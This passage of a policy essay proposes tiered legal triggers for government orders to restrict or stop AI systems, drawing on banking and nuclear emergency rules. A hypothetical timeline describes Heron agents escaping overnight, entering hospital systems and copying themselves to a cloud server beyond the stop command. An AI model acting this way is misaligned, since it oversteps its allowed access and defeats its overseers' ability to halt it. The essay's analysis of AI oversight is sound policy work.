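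Banking law is strictest at the bottom of its scale, where the bank is nearly insolvent. There are two good reasons for AI law to differ. First, another bank can often take over a failed bank's accounts within days, and insurance covers most depositors, but a hospital that loses an AI system may not find a replacement that quickly. Second, capital ratios, though imperfect, measure a bank's condition better than any current test measures the chance of an AI disaster.

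### An illustrative set of tiers

The following scheme is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It puts all five candidate triggers into three tiers, and the first table gives the rules for each tier.

| | Tier 1: investigate | Tier 2: restrict | Tier 3: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe, both that the trigger is met and that Tier 2 would not be enough |
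| Measures | Preserve records, admit inspectors, suspend named accounts, limit one capability | Throttle the system, disable several capabilities, cut its internet access | Suspend the system, including internal use; disconnect servers |
| Duration | 72 hours | 14 days in total | 72 hours, or 14 days in total if a judge agrees |
| Review | Lapses without new evidence | Court hearing within seven days | Judge's approval beforehand if possible, otherwise within 24 hours |
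| Must the authority act? | Yes, at least by inspecting | Yes, or give written reasons | No, but it must record why it refused |

Only a court could extend an order past 14 days, as in the earlier draft clause on lapsing orders. The second table shows what would satisfy each trigger.

| Trigger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | One independent test finds a grave capability | A different kind of test confirms it, and the safeguards would not prevent its use | As Tier 2, and the developer cannot or will not restrict the system |
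| Serious incident | A near miss that could have caused grave harm | One death or $20 million in damage, with more harm likely | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, with more harm likely |
| Loss of control | The system enters outside computers without permission or interferes with an attempt to stop it | The developer has not shown that it can prevent a repeat | The developer cannot stop the system |
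| Stolen weights | A large, unexplained transfer of data | A copy of a dangerous model has left the developer's systems | Somebody is running the copy on servers that officials can identify |
| Warning | A specific warning from a source in a position to know | Officials confirm its technical claims | As Tier 2, and an attack is imminent |

The figures for deaths and damage at Tier 3 come from Lieu's bill, and the other figures are only examples. A lower damage threshold is easier to justify at Tier 2 because the measures are less burdensome and further harm must be likely, so ordinary software failures that have already ended would not qualify.

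Theft needs its own measures. At Tier 1, Northlake would block the suspicious address and secure its remaining copies. At Tier 2, cloud companies would have to look for the stolen model and refuse to run it. At Tier 3, the order would go to whoever owned the servers, so Northlake's customers could keep using Heron.

Several columns combine triggers. A test result qualifies for Tier 2 only with evidence about safeguards, and a warning qualifies only when officials have checked the facts. A serious incident qualifies on its own because the harm is itself evidence that something has gone wrong.

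### Four hours on a Saturday

Suppose Northlake uses a group of Heron agents to maintain its own software, and they get out overnight.

- **2:00 a.m.** A hospital group reports that AI agents have entered its appointment system from Northlake's network. The evidence meets Tier 1 for loss of control. The duty officer orders Northlake to save its logs and stop these agents from reaching outside networks, and sends inspectors.
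- **2:40 a.m.** Northlake reports that it has cut the agents off.
- **4:00 a.m.** Inspectors reading the logs find that some agents have since entered two more hospitals. Northlake's repair has failed, which meets Tier 2. The minister orders it to cut internet access for every Heron agent, including those that customers run. The ordinary chat service stays up.
- **5:30 a.m.** Northlake discovers that agents have started copies of themselves on a rented cloud server, where its stop command doesn't work. This meets Tier 3.
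- **5:50 a.m.** A judge approves an order by telephone. The cloud company disconnects the server at 6:00 a.m., and Northlake shuts down its internal agents.

The minister could have suspended the chat service too, but that would not have affected the copies. Reaching Tier 3 allows a minister to use the strongest measures, but some of them may not make sense in a given case.

If the failed stop command had been the first thing anyone reported, the minister could have gone to Tier 3 at once. On Monday, once Northlake has shown that no copies remain, the order can drop to Tier 2 while engineers find out how the agents escaped. Lowering the tier should be as easy as raising it, because a minister who expects a long fight over lifting a restriction will be slower to impose it.

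Reporting deadlines would not have helped here. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The tiered scheme depended on a hospital noticing the intrusion at two in the morning and reaching somebody with the power to act. If the hospital's message had sat in an inbox until Monday, as OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread for a day and a half, the tiers would have made no difference.

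### Wasted steps, near misses and hesitation

Critics of tiers can point to the two hours between the first and second orders, and that delay is a real drawback. A minister who could have stopped everything at 2:00 a.m. might have protected the other two hospitals. But a minister whose only option was to stop everything might equally have waited for better evidence.

Letting the government start at any tier removes most of the problem. China's national plan tells officials to raise the response level "decisively" for unlikely but very dangerous events, according to Xinhua. It also requires an immediate report of any event that might become major, even if it does not yet meet the criteria for its grade. An AI statute should expressly permit both. Otherwise a developer could argue in court that the minister had to try Tier 1 first.

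Companies may also try to stay just below a threshold. If $20 million in damage opens Tier 2, Northlake's accountants might report $19 million. Avoiding a trigger is welcome when it reduces the danger, as when a bank raises extra capital to stay above 5% or Northlake stops Osprey early to limit losses. It is harmful when the company changes the measurement without reducing the danger. Overlapping triggers make that harder. Nuclear plants can reach the same emergency class through failed barriers or radiation readings, a redundancy that NEI says is intentional. Northlake could dispute the damage figure, but it would also have to explain why its repair had failed.

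Hesitation over using the top tier is harder to fix. A minister who shuts down a popular model will face angry customers the same day, but nobody will see the disaster that the order prevented. Milder tiers can make this worse by letting the minister appear to act without ordering a shutdown. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, a policy director at METR warned that giving up "binary thresholds" could produce a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and nobody ever decides to stop. The same could happen to a government that renews a Tier 1 order every few weeks.

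A statute can require a minister to consider escalating without requiring them to escalate. For example, after a third Tier 1 order against the same system within 90 days, the minister could have to move to Tier 2 or explain to the legislature why not. Exercises would also help, since a minister who has rehearsed the telephone call to a judge is less likely to lose an hour working out who should make it. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers, whose safety frameworks still lack a consistent approach to escalation, and ministers need the practice at least as much.

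The nuclear institute warns that overestimating a threat can also hurt people, for example during an evacuation. The illustrative scheme therefore lets the minister use Tier 3 only if there is evidence that Tier 2 would not be enough.

### Keeping the triggers up to date

The yearly revision in Lieu's bill can change which companies and systems the law covers, but not which incidents. If AI systems start causing a kind of emergency that Congress did not foresee, the Secretary can bring the responsible company under the law but still has no power to give it an order.

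Other fields have often been slow to revise their triggers. China's 2025 plan replaced a 2005 decision. American bank categories still depended on capital when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, although the auditors had urged regulators in 2011 to consider adding other signals.

The nuclear industry did better after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the plant's power. A year later the American regulator ordered plants to install reliable water-level gauges in their spent fuel pools. In November 2012 the NEI guidance added three triggers that use those gauges. These triggers needed new instruments first, and AI triggers often will too. A trigger that depends on what agents do inside a company is useless until the company keeps records that its agents cannot alter.

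The nuclear industry has continued to revise its guidance, and one version draws partly on operating experience (NEI, 2024). Plants can change their own triggers but need the NRC's approval for any change that would make the emergency plan less effective. In 2026 the NRC proposed loosening its own requirements, including through wider use of emergency planning that sets goals and gives plants more freedom in how to meet them. Revision can therefore weaken triggers as well as improve them, so a statute should require public reasons for either kind of change.

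For AI, the legislature should decide which dangers justify an order and what each tier permits. The ordering authority could update the technical details, such as test methods, scores and the list of barriers, after consulting independent experts. But an authority that can rewrite its own trigger can give itself more power. A change that makes orders easier to issue could take effect at once for Tier 1, where mistakes do little harm. For the higher tiers, such a change should lapse after 60 days unless the legislature approves it.

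A yearly review would catch gradual changes in what models can do. The authority should also have to review the triggers within a month of any Tier 3 order, and after any serious incident in which it gave no order. A review is easier to forget when there was no order, because no company is demanding an explanation.
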